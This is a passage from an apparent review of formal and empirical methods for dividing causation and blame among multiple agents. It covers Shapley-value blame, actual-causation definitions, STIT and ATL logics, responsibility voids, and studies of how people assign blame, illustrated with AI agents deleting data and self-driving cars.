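The 2022 paper settles such questions by assuming a Gumbel-Max model, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) had applied to decision processes in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Each possible outcome gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score happens. This reproduces the original probabilities. A replay keeps the random numbers but uses the changed probabilities. The model also guarantees counterfactual stability, which means the replay can switch to a different outcome only if the intervention made that outcome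 more likely relative to the recorded one. In the warning example, the Gumbel-Max answer is 0.6. If a warning had left C's probability of deleting at 0.5, the replay would never change what C did.

This is a sensible default, but the record cannot confirm it. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out in their paper on agent-specific effects that stability alone also does not single out one answer. They use a different assumption, noise monotonicity, in which the analyst ranks the possible outcomes and assumes that a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked one. Once the ranking is chosen, this assumption determines the answer. In their tests on a simulation whose true model they knew, a wrong ranking could distort the estimates considerably, although exactly reversing the right ranking distorted them relatively little.

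### Blame for falling short of the best

An investigator may want to divide blame for a team's usual performance instead of for one event. The 2021 paper by Triantafyllou and colleagues, which the discussion of the Shapley value drew on, starts from the team's expected return, J. This is the sum of rewards it can expect, with later rewards counting slightly less. The thing to blame is inefficiency:

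Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual joint policy)

A group's inefficiency is the gain its members could have achieved by themselves, as in the earlier Shapley calculation.

They consider three familiar conditions: efficiency, symmetry, and no blame for an agent that makes no difference to any group. They add *performance monotonicity*, which requires that an agent's blame not rise when it alone changes its policy and the team does at least as well as before. They prove that no method can satisfy all four.

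The proof needs only two agents. The lost data can illustrate it, with the paper's numbers scaled to $90,000. B and C get a chance to recover the data. Each can do nothing, apply a quick patch or run a full restore. A patch by either agent recovers $40,500 worth of data and makes a full restore impossible.

| | C does nothing | C patches | C restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B does nothing | 0 | $40,500 | $90,000 |
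| B patches | $40,500 | $40,500 | $40,500 |
| B restores | $90,000 | $40,500 | $90,000 |

If both do nothing, the shortfall is $90,000. Either could have recovered everything, so symmetry and efficiency require $45,000 of blame each. If B patches and C still does nothing, the shortfall drops to $49,500. C can no longer improve the result, so its blame must be zero, and efficiency then requires B to bear the whole $49,500. B's patch saves the company $40,500 but increases B's blame by $4,500.

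The Shapley value satisfies the first three conditions, so it must give this answer. B's patch removed C's opportunity to help, and with it C's share of the blame. This has some justification, since B did rule out a full restore, but C was not going to run one. An agent that wanted to keep its blame low would learn to leave the data lost.

Such incentives matter when agents know in advance how blame will be assigned. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* treats this as a choice of strategy, in which a driver weighs travel time against the penalty for being responsible for a collision.

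### Average participation

One way to keep performance monotonicity is to blame each agent only for what it could have improved alone. The 2021 paper calls this marginal contribution. When B and C both do nothing, it assigns each of them $90,000 of blame, for a total of twice the shortfall. In the deletion example, it assigns all the blame to A and none to B or C, as the but-for test would.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise, *average participation*. The method takes every group of one or more agents, divides the group's inefficiency equally among its pivotal members, and averages each agent's shares over all the groups. An agent is pivotal if adding it to some group would let that group achieve more.

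Five of the seven groups in the deletion example could have saved the data: {A}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and all three. A's share of the loss is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/7 = 1/3, or $30,000. B and C each get (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/7 = 4/21, or about $17,100. About $25,700 of the loss is left unassigned, so an insurer that needs the full amount can't use this method.

In the recovery story, B's blame falls from $45,000 to $33,000 when it patches. But average participation rules out a rise only if the same agents remain pivotal, and here C stops being pivotal. If the patch had recovered only $4,500, B's blame would have risen to $57,000. So average participation only partly satisfies performance monotonicity, in addition to violating efficiency.

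In the paper's first experiment, one agent steers a figure across an 8-by-8 grid towards a goal worth 1 point, past squares that deduct 0.5. A second agent can take over a move for a penalty of 0.05, and the figure then makes the best move. The second agent used a model of the first agent's reliability to learn when to step in, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy. Under average participation and marginal contribution, the second agent received the least blame when its model was correct. Under the Shapley value, it could have received less blame by acting on a false belief about its partner.

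Another experiment compared the methods in cases that need different amounts of coordination. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all kept choosing the wrong one of two actions. The team needed a total weight of 1, 7, 9 or 10 on the right action, so at least one, two, three or four agents had to change. The Shapley value always assigned 100 per cent of the inefficiency. Average participation assigned less as more agents had to change, with totals of 100, 33, 13 and 7 per cent by the paper's formula. When the required weight was 7, marginal contribution assigned nothing, while the Banzhaf index assigned 125 per cent.

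All these methods require the agents' policies, which an investigator may only be able to estimate. The paper therefore introduces *Blackstone consistency*, the requirement that uncertainty about the policies never increase an agent's blame. It is named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to make one innocent person suffer. An investigator can meet the requirement by calculating an agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and using the lowest figure. In the experiments, the ordinary method of using a single best estimate typically over-blamed agents, and the excess grew with uncertainty. The cautious version of the Shapley value never over-blamed them, but it assigned less total blame as uncertainty grew. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that agents with reduced penalties have less reason to improve.

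They also describe a case that counts against measuring blame by the best available policy at all. Two cars collide at a junction. One driver ignored a stop sign, but nothing else that driver could have done would have prevented the crash. The other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. Under this measure, the driver who obeyed the law gets more of the blame.

### When the assassin watches the bodyguard

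The 2022 paper returns to the question of which actions caused a single event. It begins with a sequential version of bogus prevention. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin, who poisons the coffee only if he has seen the antidote go in, then poisons it, and the victim survives. Under the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, because the victim would die if one removed the antidote but held the poisoning fixed. But the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote.

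A normality ranking can exclude that strange world, so Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic devised a case in which a ranking doesn't help. The bodyguard can put the antidote in the victim's water or wine, and it works only on poison in the same drink. The assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

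If we hold fixed that the poison is in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. The 2015 version therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, even though the assassin would have countered any choice the bodyguard made. A normality ranking would treat worlds where the poison and antidote end up in the same drink as abnormal. If we exclude those worlds, the bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause, but neither does the assassin's, so the death is left without a cause.

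Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two conditions that a definition should meet:

- *Counterfactual eligibility*: an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the replay that shows it to be a cause.
- *Actual cause-witness minimality*: the cause and its contingency, taken together, must contain no unnecessary action. AC3 asks this only of the cause.

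Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. The actions in that set whose agents had the same information in both the actual run and the replay form the cause, and the rest form the contingency. In the water-and-wine case, changing the assassin's action is enough to prevent the outcome, so the poisoning alone is the cause.

The sorting matters when C checks the storage before acting. Apart from blocking A, the only way to save the data is to stop both B's command and C's reaction. The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, would count C's inaction as part of the cause. The new definition doesn't, because C did nothing after finding the storage empty, but would have found it full in the replay. It counts B's command as the cause, under the contingency that C still does nothing.

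The timed variant is harder for the new definition, which allows only actions in a contingency and so cannot hold EC at 0. C sent its command without seeing B's, so saving the data requires stopping both. The definition therefore counts B and C as a joint cause, even though C's command erased nothing. Du and Chen's auditing method avoids this by discarding any message whose effect never reached the outcome before applying the 2015 definition.

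Reactions also distort the degree of responsibility. Suppose B is the only sender and its program repeats the command if the first attempt fails. Saving the data now requires stopping both attempts, so B's persistence lowers its degree from 1 to 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's measure. The 2022 paper proposes a family of measures that don't count an agent's own actions in the contingency, which keeps B's degree at 1. These measures also take a weighted average over all the causes of an outcome instead of using only the smallest cause.

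### How often the definitions go wrong

The researchers tested whether such cases are rare using Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards from their hands for prizes. In their version, two agents play as a team against two opponents, and the team with the higher total bid takes each prize. For each hand size from four to eight cards, they generated 50 games that the agents failed to win, then searched each game for every cause of the failure that involved up to four actions.

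With six cards each, the two agents make 12 choices in a game. In at least half the games, the 2015 version counted two or more of those choices as parts of causes even though they violated counterfactual eligibility, and the but-for test counted three or more such choices. Most games had at least 13 causes under the 2015 version, and four or more of them violated minimality.

In the most affected game, correcting the violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the measure. These figures are maximums and don't show the typical size of the error. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the most sensitive to violations of eligibility, but violations of minimality changed its results in only one game out of 250.

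Even under the same definition, the choice of measure also affected how responsibility was divided. In one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, the new definition found 19 combinations of cause and witness. As the measures took more of this information into account, the larger share of responsibility moved from one agent to the other. The researchers knew every policy and every random draw, which an investigator of a real incident would not.

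### Effects that pass through other agents

In the sepsis case, an investigator may want to know how much of a recommendation's effect depended on the clinician's response. *Agent-Specific Effects* measures this with an artificial replay. The AI's original recommendation and later actions are kept as they were, but the clinician acts as he or she would have after the alternative recommendation. Any change in the outcome must then have come through the clinician.

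The researchers tried this in a simulator where the AI chooses among eight treatments each round, and treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. From 100 failed treatments at each level of the clinician's trust in the AI, they kept the 9,197 alternative actions that would have given at least an 80 per cent chance of success. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, the effect through the clinician exceeded 0.75 for close to 40 per cent of the AI's actions, so blaming the AI for the whole difference would often have been a mistake. As expected, the effect fell to zero when the clinician always followed the AI. The simulator did not determine a unique causal model, so these figures depend on a chosen ranking for noise monotonicity, but five other randomly chosen sets of rankings gave similar patterns.

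In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the total effect of an action into the part that comes from how agents act afterwards and the part that comes from the change in the environment's state. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. About 0.374 of that 0.82 came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and about 0.446 from the change in the patient's condition.

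The method uses the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician, because the effects measured through each of them separately don't add up to the joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95 per cent.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the division to adjust an agent's blame to reflect what the agent could foresee. We might expect a clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI to predict the effect on the patient but not the AI's later responses. Leaving out the part that ran through the AI reduces the clinician's blame to 73.5 per cent of the full amount.

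The method can give a score of zero to an agent that only gives orders, even when its orders affect the outcome. In a delivery task, a language model told two trained agents what to pick up and where to take it. When the researchers forced one of them to pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions and sent the object to a new destination. It still scored zero, because it could not move anything itself and the method credits the effect to the agent that carried out the instruction. This is the reverse of the gang example, where the 2015 definition cleared the follower who obeyed. To find out what difference a planner's order made, an investigator has to change the order itself and replay the run from there.

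## What can formal logics of responsibility express and check?

Replaying a run shows how one incident might have gone differently. An operator may also want to know in advance whether some agent will always be able to prevent a loss, and answering that requires considering every possible run. A formal logic lets an analyst write a claim such as "B could have prevented this" precisely enough for a program called a model checker to test. The analyst describes the system as a set of states, with the actions open to each agent and the result of every combination of actions. The model checker then checks whether the claim is true in that description.

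### Two kinds of formula

STIT logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", describes what agents bring about. Its central formula, [B]D, reads "B sees to it that D". If D stands for the loss of the data, the formula is true when B's choice guarantees the loss, whatever the other agents choose. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) also uses an operator, □, for what is settled, so □D means that the loss will happen whatever anyone does. To say that B really brought about the loss, an analyst adds that □D is false.

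In the deletion example, no single agent sees to it that the data are lost. A's grant of access leaves open the possibility that B and C both hold back, and B's command leaves open the possibility that A refuses. A group's choice leaves open only the possibilities that every member's choice leaves open, a rule that *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) writes as an intersection of sets. A's grant and B's command together guarantee the loss, so [{A, B}]D is true, and so is [{A, C}]D. {A, B} and {A, C} are the two minimal sufficient sets of the NESS test.

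Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published in 2002, describes what agents are able to do. The formula ⟨⟨B, C⟩⟩ G ¬D means that B and C have a joint strategy that keeps the data safe at every later moment, whatever the other agents do. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for every situation. The formula can be true even if B and C both send delete commands, because it describes only what they could have done. In *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, Khaitovich (2022) considers STIT's main advantage to be that it can express both what agents can do and what they actually choose.

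Richer versions of STIT add mental states and duties. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) has operators for what an agent knows, intends and ought to do, so K_C[C]D means "C knows that it is seeing to it that the data are lost". *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) adds time, so its formulas can express duties that persist. Rong and Ding also prove that the logic is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a formula is valid.

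### A loss that neither agent could have prevented

Suppose access to the database is already open, so only B and C matter, and both send their commands. Then [B]D and [C]D are both true, because either command guarantees the loss. Each agent brought the loss about, but whether either failed to prevent it is a separate question.

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) defines passive responsibility as "allowing" an outcome. An agent allowed an outcome if the agent could have avoided it by following a different strategy while the others kept theirs. This is the but-for test applied to strategies, so neither B nor C allowed the loss.

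Many logicians use a stricter rule, under which an agent is responsible if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome *whatever* the others did. They take this from Harry Frankfurt's principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, although Frankfurt constructed cases against it. ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ G ¬D and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G ¬D are false, while ⟨⟨B, C⟩⟩ G ¬D is true, so under this rule there is a responsibility void, in which the pair is responsible for the loss but neither member is. If A still controls access, the void disappears, because A could have refused and so is responsible on its own.

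*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) finds the same structure in American clemency procedures. In many states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support the petition. If both refuse, each refusal guarantees the execution, and neither party could have prevented it alone. This is still true when they decide in turn, because the board cannot save the prisoner by itself, and once it has refused, the governor cannot either.

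Having agents choose in a fixed order removes some responsibility voids. In another example, a dance team must send a woman and a man in the same colour to an opening ceremony. If Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) reviews other definitions, some of which fill the responsibility void between B and C. If B acts first, its command removes the last chance of saving the data, so B alone sees to the loss. B is also "second-order" responsible, because if it had held back, C could have saved the data and would have been responsible for any loss. If B and C act at the same time, both are responsible under a best-effort rule, because each could have done more to avoid the loss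 by holding back.

### Which procedures exclude voids?

Much of the debate about voids concerns committees. Suppose three people decide whether to interview a job candidate by voting on whether she is a good researcher, a good teacher and a reliable administrator. They invite her if a majority says yes on every question. If each member says no to a different question, every question gets two yes votes and the committee invites her, although each member thinks she falls short. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that in such a case nobody is responsible for the decision.

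Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees replied that each member could have voted no on all three questions, which would have made the invitation less likely. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) agree, provided that members may vote against their real opinions. They prove that no void can arise if the decision rule is monotonic, which roughly means that each question always counts in the same direction.

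Other rules allow voids. Suppose three agents vote yes or no on each of three servers, and a backup works only if exactly one server gets a majority. Each agent votes yes on only one server, and each picks a different one, so no server gets a majority and the data are lost. If the other two agents are equally likely to vote yes or no on each server, an agent that votes yes on exactly one server gives the backup a 33/64 chance of working, and any other vote gives it a lower chance. Every agent did the best it could alone, though any two could have saved the data by agreeing on a server.

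In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure without a dictator can exclude voids only if it sometimes makes different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. They count someone as responsible for a feature if that person causally contributed to it and had an option that was less likely to contribute. In their example, a hiring vote ends in a three-way tie, and the chair picks Ben, a social choice theorist. The member who voted for Alice, also a social choice theorist, is responsible for the choice of field but not for the appointment of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie, an econometrician.

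The rule that an agent is responsible only if they had a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome excludes even more procedures. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study yes-or-no decisions in which everyone can see the earlier moves. They prove that a procedure has no void if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, it reaches a point where one agent can force either answer. For example, a dean may decide a question or pass it to a committee. The dean is responsible for every result, including those the committee reaches, and no committee member is ever responsible.

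This theorem requires someone to be responsible whether the decision is yes or no. Suppose a nuclear launch needs a presidential order and two officers turning keys at once. All three people are responsible if the missiles launch, but nobody is responsible if they don't. When only one answer is harmful, a veto is enough to make someone responsible for the harm, as with A's control over access. The theorem also fails for decisions with three possible answers.

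Mohsen and Naumov deal only with harmful outcomes and ask how to design a procedure so that at least *k* agents are responsible for every harm. Their algorithm works backwards from the harm:

1. Label every point from which the harm is inevitable 0.
2. Label 1 every remaining point from which a single choice leads to a point labelled 0, and any point from which all choices lead to points already labelled.
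3. Repeat with 2, 3 and so on. The label of the starting point is the largest possible *k*.

Suppose A, B and C decide in that order in the deletion example. The loss is inevitable after A's grant and B's command, so that point gets 0. B's decision gets 1, and so does C's decision if B has held back. A's decision gets 2. Two agents can therefore be responsible for every loss, but not three. The algorithm achieves this by giving one agent control of both delete commands, so that A and that agent could each have prevented any loss. When B and C are separate and all three agents act, only A could have prevented the loss, so splitting the work reduced the number of responsible agents.

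Mohsen and Naumov want several agents to be responsible in case one fails. Jiang and Naumov treat the same situation as a fault, because each agent may leave the problem to the others and blame them afterwards. Neither approach accounts for whether the agents are copies that would make the same mistake. If they are, having a second agent able to prevent a loss adds little protection.

### Having a strategy without knowing it

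In 2017, an English county council used straws to decide who got a seat after a tied vote. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one. Whichever he picks, he could have prevented the result by picking the other. But blaming him would be odd, since he couldn't tell which straw was which. Naumov and Tao credit Vahid Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2019), among others, with the usual remedy, which holds an agent responsible only if it also knew which strategy would prevent the outcome.

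With this requirement, the theorem about dictators splits into a sufficient condition and a weaker necessary one. A procedure has no void if every course of the decision gives some agent a point at which it knows how to force either answer. The necessary condition is that some agent knows how to force one answer and has an action that would force the other, even if it does not know which action that is. This weaker condition does not exclude every void.

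### Responsible groups and their members

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, begin with groups and then divide responsibility among the members. They describe an interaction as a tree of possible moves, including moves by chance, and record which situations each agent can tell apart. A group can be responsible in three ways, each of which requires that no smaller group within it would do:

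- *Forward* responsibility: before the run, the group has a strategy that guarantees that the harm will not happen.
- *Strategic backward* responsibility: at some point in the actual run, the group still had such a strategy, given what its members knew.
- *Causal backward* responsibility: another strategy would have avoided the harm, given the strategies the others were following, even if the group could not have known them.

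Suppose three accident victims each need a helper and four bystanders arrive one after another. Any three bystanders can save everyone, so all four have the same forward responsibility, 1/4. If only the first and third help, one victim dies. Only the fourth bears strategic backward responsibility, because only the fourth could be certain that helping would save the last victim. Now suppose only the first helps, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third then bears 2/3 of the causal responsibility, and the second and fourth bear 1/6 each.

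Baier and colleagues prove a theorem linking forward and backward responsibility for agents that never forget what they have seen and done. If a group has forward responsibility, then in every run that ends in the harm, that group or some part of it has strategic backward responsibility. An operator can therefore determine before deployment which group will be responsible for any loss.

With access open, B and C form a responsible pair in all three senses, and the Shapley value gives each of them half, even if B's command arrives first. Baier and colleagues defend this kind of result in the case of Suzy and Billy. They object to supposing that Billy throws and his rock misses, because a rock is not an agent and makes no choices. They add that if two assassins shoot at the same moment, we hold both responsible whichever bullet arrives first. This is a good argument about moral responsibility,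 but it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know whose command erased the data.

### Two vehicles on a snowy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib (2026), adds probability. In its main example, the two self-driving cars that both fail to brake have responsibility shares of 0.64 and 0.24. These shares depend on the characteristic function, which assigns each group the probability of harm when its members keep their actual strategies and everyone else does whatever makes the harm least likely.

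| Cars that keep to not braking | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First | Second brakes | 0.6 |
| Second | First brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | – | 1 |

The first car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, for an average of 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, for an average of 0.24.

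Leaving the unavoidable 0.12 unassigned avoids a conflict between two of the conditions in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021): that somebody is responsible for every undesirable outcome, and that everyone has a strategy sure to keep them free of responsibility. The two cannot both hold for a lone driver who may skid whatever she does.

An agent's responsibility can fall when the harm is described more broadly, contrary to another claim by Mu and Najib. Suppose A can grant or refuse access, and if A grants it, B must delete one of two databases. A grants access and B deletes the first. Each bears half the responsibility for the loss of the first database. But for the loss of at least one database, A bears all the responsibility and B none, because A's grant alone guaranteed that one would be deleted. Mu and Najib also claim that responsibility for "either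 of two harms" is at most the sum for the two separately. This fails in the same case, and their proof reverses an inequality.

The logic PATL-SR extends a probabilistic version of ATL with formulas about these shares of responsibility. For example, ⟨{1, 2}⟩ D≤0.5 [bCR₁(σ, ○crash)] means that if both cars follow the strategies σ, car 1's responsibility for a crash at the next step is at most 0.5. The formula is false when neither car brakes.

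When agents consider their own responsibility in choosing strategies, each maximises its expected reward minus λ times its responsibility, where λ is a penalty. Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In their example, braking is worth 3 to the first car and 1 to the second, not braking is worth 2 and 3, and a crash is worth −3 and −1. With λ set to 10, they report an equilibrium in which the cars brake with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. However, the formulas behind these figures give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the shares of 0.64 and 0.24.

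The values in the table give a different equilibrium, in which the first car always brakes and the second never does. The first car gains from braking whatever the second does. When the first car brakes, braking by the second would lower the chance of a crash only from 0.2 to 0.12, so the second car's responsibility for not braking is 0.08. The resulting penalty of 0.8 is less than the extra 2 it earns by not braking. The second car would brake only if λ exceeded 24. A responsibility penalty has less influence on the second car when the first is better at stopping.

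### How large a system can be checked?

Mu and Najib prove that checking a PATL-SR formula is in PSPACE, which means that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, though the running time may grow exponentially. The same bound applies to finding an equilibrium when the outcome has a simple form, such as "a crash eventually happens" or "a crash never happens".

They report no implementation, so the practical limit has to be estimated. Their algorithm solves an optimisation problem for every coalition. If each coalition took a tenth of a second, 10 agents would take under two minutes, 20 would take 29 hours and 30 would take more than three years. The model also grows quickly, since 10 agents with 10 internal states each have 10 billion joint states.

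Other methods look cheaper, partly because their authors measure the size of the problem differently.

| What to check | How the system is written down | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can *k* agents be responsible for every harm? (Mohsen and Naumov) | Graph of all decision points | Polynomial time |
| Is a given group responsible? (Baier and colleagues) | Tree of all possible runs | Polynomial time |
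| Is the procedure free of voids? (Jiang and Naumov) | Logical formula | Π₃-complete, two levels above NP |
| Does a responsibility formula hold? (Mu and Najib) | Table of states and joint actions | PSPACE |

Even a polynomial-time algorithm can be slow when its input is a tree of all possible runs, because 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row produce more than a billion branches. A logical formula can describe the same procedure in a few lines, but checking is then much harder. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020) cites a proof that no program can check all ATL formulas when agents see only part of the situation but remember everything they have seen.

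These estimates also assume that somebody has written the model. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* calls full knowledge of every agent's strategy a very strong demand, especially when some of the agents are people. An AI agent that writes free text has no short list of possible actions, so the analyst has to reduce its behaviour to a few options, such as sending the delete command, holding back or warning A. A model checker cannot find a way of preventing the loss that the analyst left out.

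## How do people divide causation and blame among many agents?

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) were the first to test whether Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, published six years earlier, matches how people assign responsibility. Each of the 69 participants played ten rounds of a game in a team with three computer players. Everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participants then saw how far off each player had been and whether the team had won, and rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10.

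The rule for winning varied between participants. Some teams won if their errors added up to no more than 6, some if every player was within 2 of the right answer, and some if at least one player was exactly right. Suppose everyone has to be within 2, and John is off by 4, Toby by 3, Mark by 2 and Kathy by 1, so the team loses. Under the but-for test nobody is responsible, because either John's or Toby's error alone would have lost the round. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives John and Toby 1/2 each, or 5 on the 10-point scale. A cruder model matches blame to error and gives John 4, Toby 3, Mark 2 and Kathy 1.

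The median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61 for Chockler and Halpern's measure, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for error matching. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the best model for 52 of the 69 participants, and error matching was best for the other 17. Even so, people tended to blame a player like John more than one like Toby, although John's extra error made no difference to the result.

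### Chefs with different jobs

The triangle game could not rule out the simpler explanation that people split the blame equally among everyone who failed. All the players had the same role, so equal division and Chockler and Halpern's measure often gave the same answer. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, therefore gave team members different roles. They asked 83 students about a cooking show in which four chefs prepare two starters, a main dish and a dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter are good. The table gives the blame for a chef who made a bad starter on a losing team.

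| What went right | Equal division | Chockler and Halpern | Mean blame on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.55 |
| The main dish | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5.43 |
| The other starter | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4.46 |

Equal division predicts the same blame in the last two rows, but the students blamed the chef less when the other starter was good. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts that difference, but it also predicts that a good main dish increases the chef's blame, which did not happen. Zultan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 61 students and a computer game that had the same structure. Success by the player in the main dish's role alone again made no clear difference to blame. Blame rose when the players in the main dish's and dessert's roles both succeeded, in which case the player being judged could have won the game by succeeding too.

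The bottom row fits poorly with the later (2005 and 2015) versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Under both, a bad starter was not a cause of the loss if the other starter was good, so its chef should have a degree of responsibility of 0. The students still gave that chef more than 4 out of 7. They may have been blaming the chef partly for cooking badly.

When all four dishes were bad, the students blamed the chefs of the main dish and the dessert more than the chefs of the starters, although the measure gives each of them 1/3. Zultan and colleagues suggest that people also consider how many ways there are to make someone's action decisive. A starter becomes decisive only if the main dish and dessert both go right. The main dish becomes decisive if the dessert and either starter go right, which gives two ways. If the different ways need n₁, n₂ and so on changes, their revised formula is

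responsibility = 1/(N + 1), where N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …).

This leaves the starters at 1/3 and raises the main dish and the dessert to 1/2. The formula also correctly predicted the order of blame in a new game that required player D to succeed, along with either C or both A and B. When everyone fails, the formula assigns 0.6 to D, 0.5 to C, and 1/3 each to A and B. Forty participants gave mean blame ratings, out of 20, of 19.3 to D, 15.4 to C, 13.0 to A and 13.4 to B.

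The revised formula does not work for larger groups. In the 11–0 election, there are 252 ways to make one supporter's vote decisive, and each requires changing five other votes, so the formula gives every supporter 252/257, or about 0.98. A supporter in the 6–5 election gets 1, so almost no difference remains between the two.

### How much the team needed someone

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) explains the extra blame for the main dish differently. It calls an agent *pivotal* if acting differently would have changed the outcome. An agent's *criticality* is how much the outcome seemed to depend on that agent before anyone acted. Under the paper's simplest rule, an agent whose success is necessary has a criticality of 1, and agents who can stand in for one another split a criticality of 1 equally. In the deletion example, A has a criticality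 of 1 for the loss, and B and C have 1/2 each.

Criticality matters most when nobody acts. If three bystanders could each have stopped an attack and none did, each was pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as a lone bystander. But most people would hold the lone bystander more responsible. Criticality reflects this difference, since it is 1 for the lone bystander and 1/3 for each of the three.

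To test this, Lagnado and colleagues showed 40 people a series of team games. Participants' ratings of how critical one player was closely matched the simple rule, with a correlation of 0.97. They then rated how responsible the player was for various results. Among games where the player's criticality was the same, mean responsibility was 48 out of 100 when two changes would have made the player pivotal, 58 when one would have, and 82 when the player was already pivotal. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives 33, 50 and 100, so people's ratings rose less sharply than the formula predicts as the player came closer to being pivotal. Criticality also had a large effect. In two games where the player was equally far from being pivotal, responsibility was 25 when the player was less critical and 66 when the player was more critical.

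Criticality could even outweigh pivotality. When all four players fail, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the team needed only one success, because each was pivotal, and 1/4 if it needed all four. Participants nevertheless held a player more responsible in the team that needed everyone to succeed.

Chockler and Halpern's measure alone correlated at 0.77 with all the responsibility ratings, and criticality alone correlated at 0.67. A weighted combination of the two reached 0.90, but combining criticality with the plain but-for test reached 0.89, because the but-for test and the graded measure gave very similar predictions for these games. This experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for criticality than for grading responsibility by the number of changes.

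None of these ratings were shares of a fixed total. In Zultan and colleagues' last game, the four players' mean blame ratings added up to 61, although the maximum for one player was 20. People were willing to hold several players almost fully responsible for the same loss. The Shapley value's efficiency condition therefore doesn't describe these judgements, though it may be right for dividing a bill.

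### When somebody breaks a rule

Players in these games could fail but could not do anything forbidden. In a well-known story, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, report that people are more inclined to say the professor caused the problem if professors are not supposed to take pens. The structural equations are the same with or without the rule, so a measure that uses only the equations cannot explain the difference.

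One person's breach can also make another person seem less of a cause. In an American case of 1870, a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get it. The child was injured, and the court held that, because of their negligence, the sale was not the cause of the injury. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Causal superseding*, looked for the same effect when two people act at once. In one story, Billy and Suzy log on to a central computer at the same moment, and this unexpectedly deletes some e-mails. The 120 participants rated the statement that Suzy caused the deletion at an average of 4.12 out of 7 when Billy was allowed to log on and 2.13 when he was forbidden to, although Suzy did the same thing in both cases.

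Kominsky and colleagues told participants about a motion detector that goes off when Billy and Suzy enter a room. Participants saw Suzy as less of a cause when Billy broke a rule by entering, if the detector needed two people to set it off, but his breach had no noticeable effect on her rating if one person was enough.

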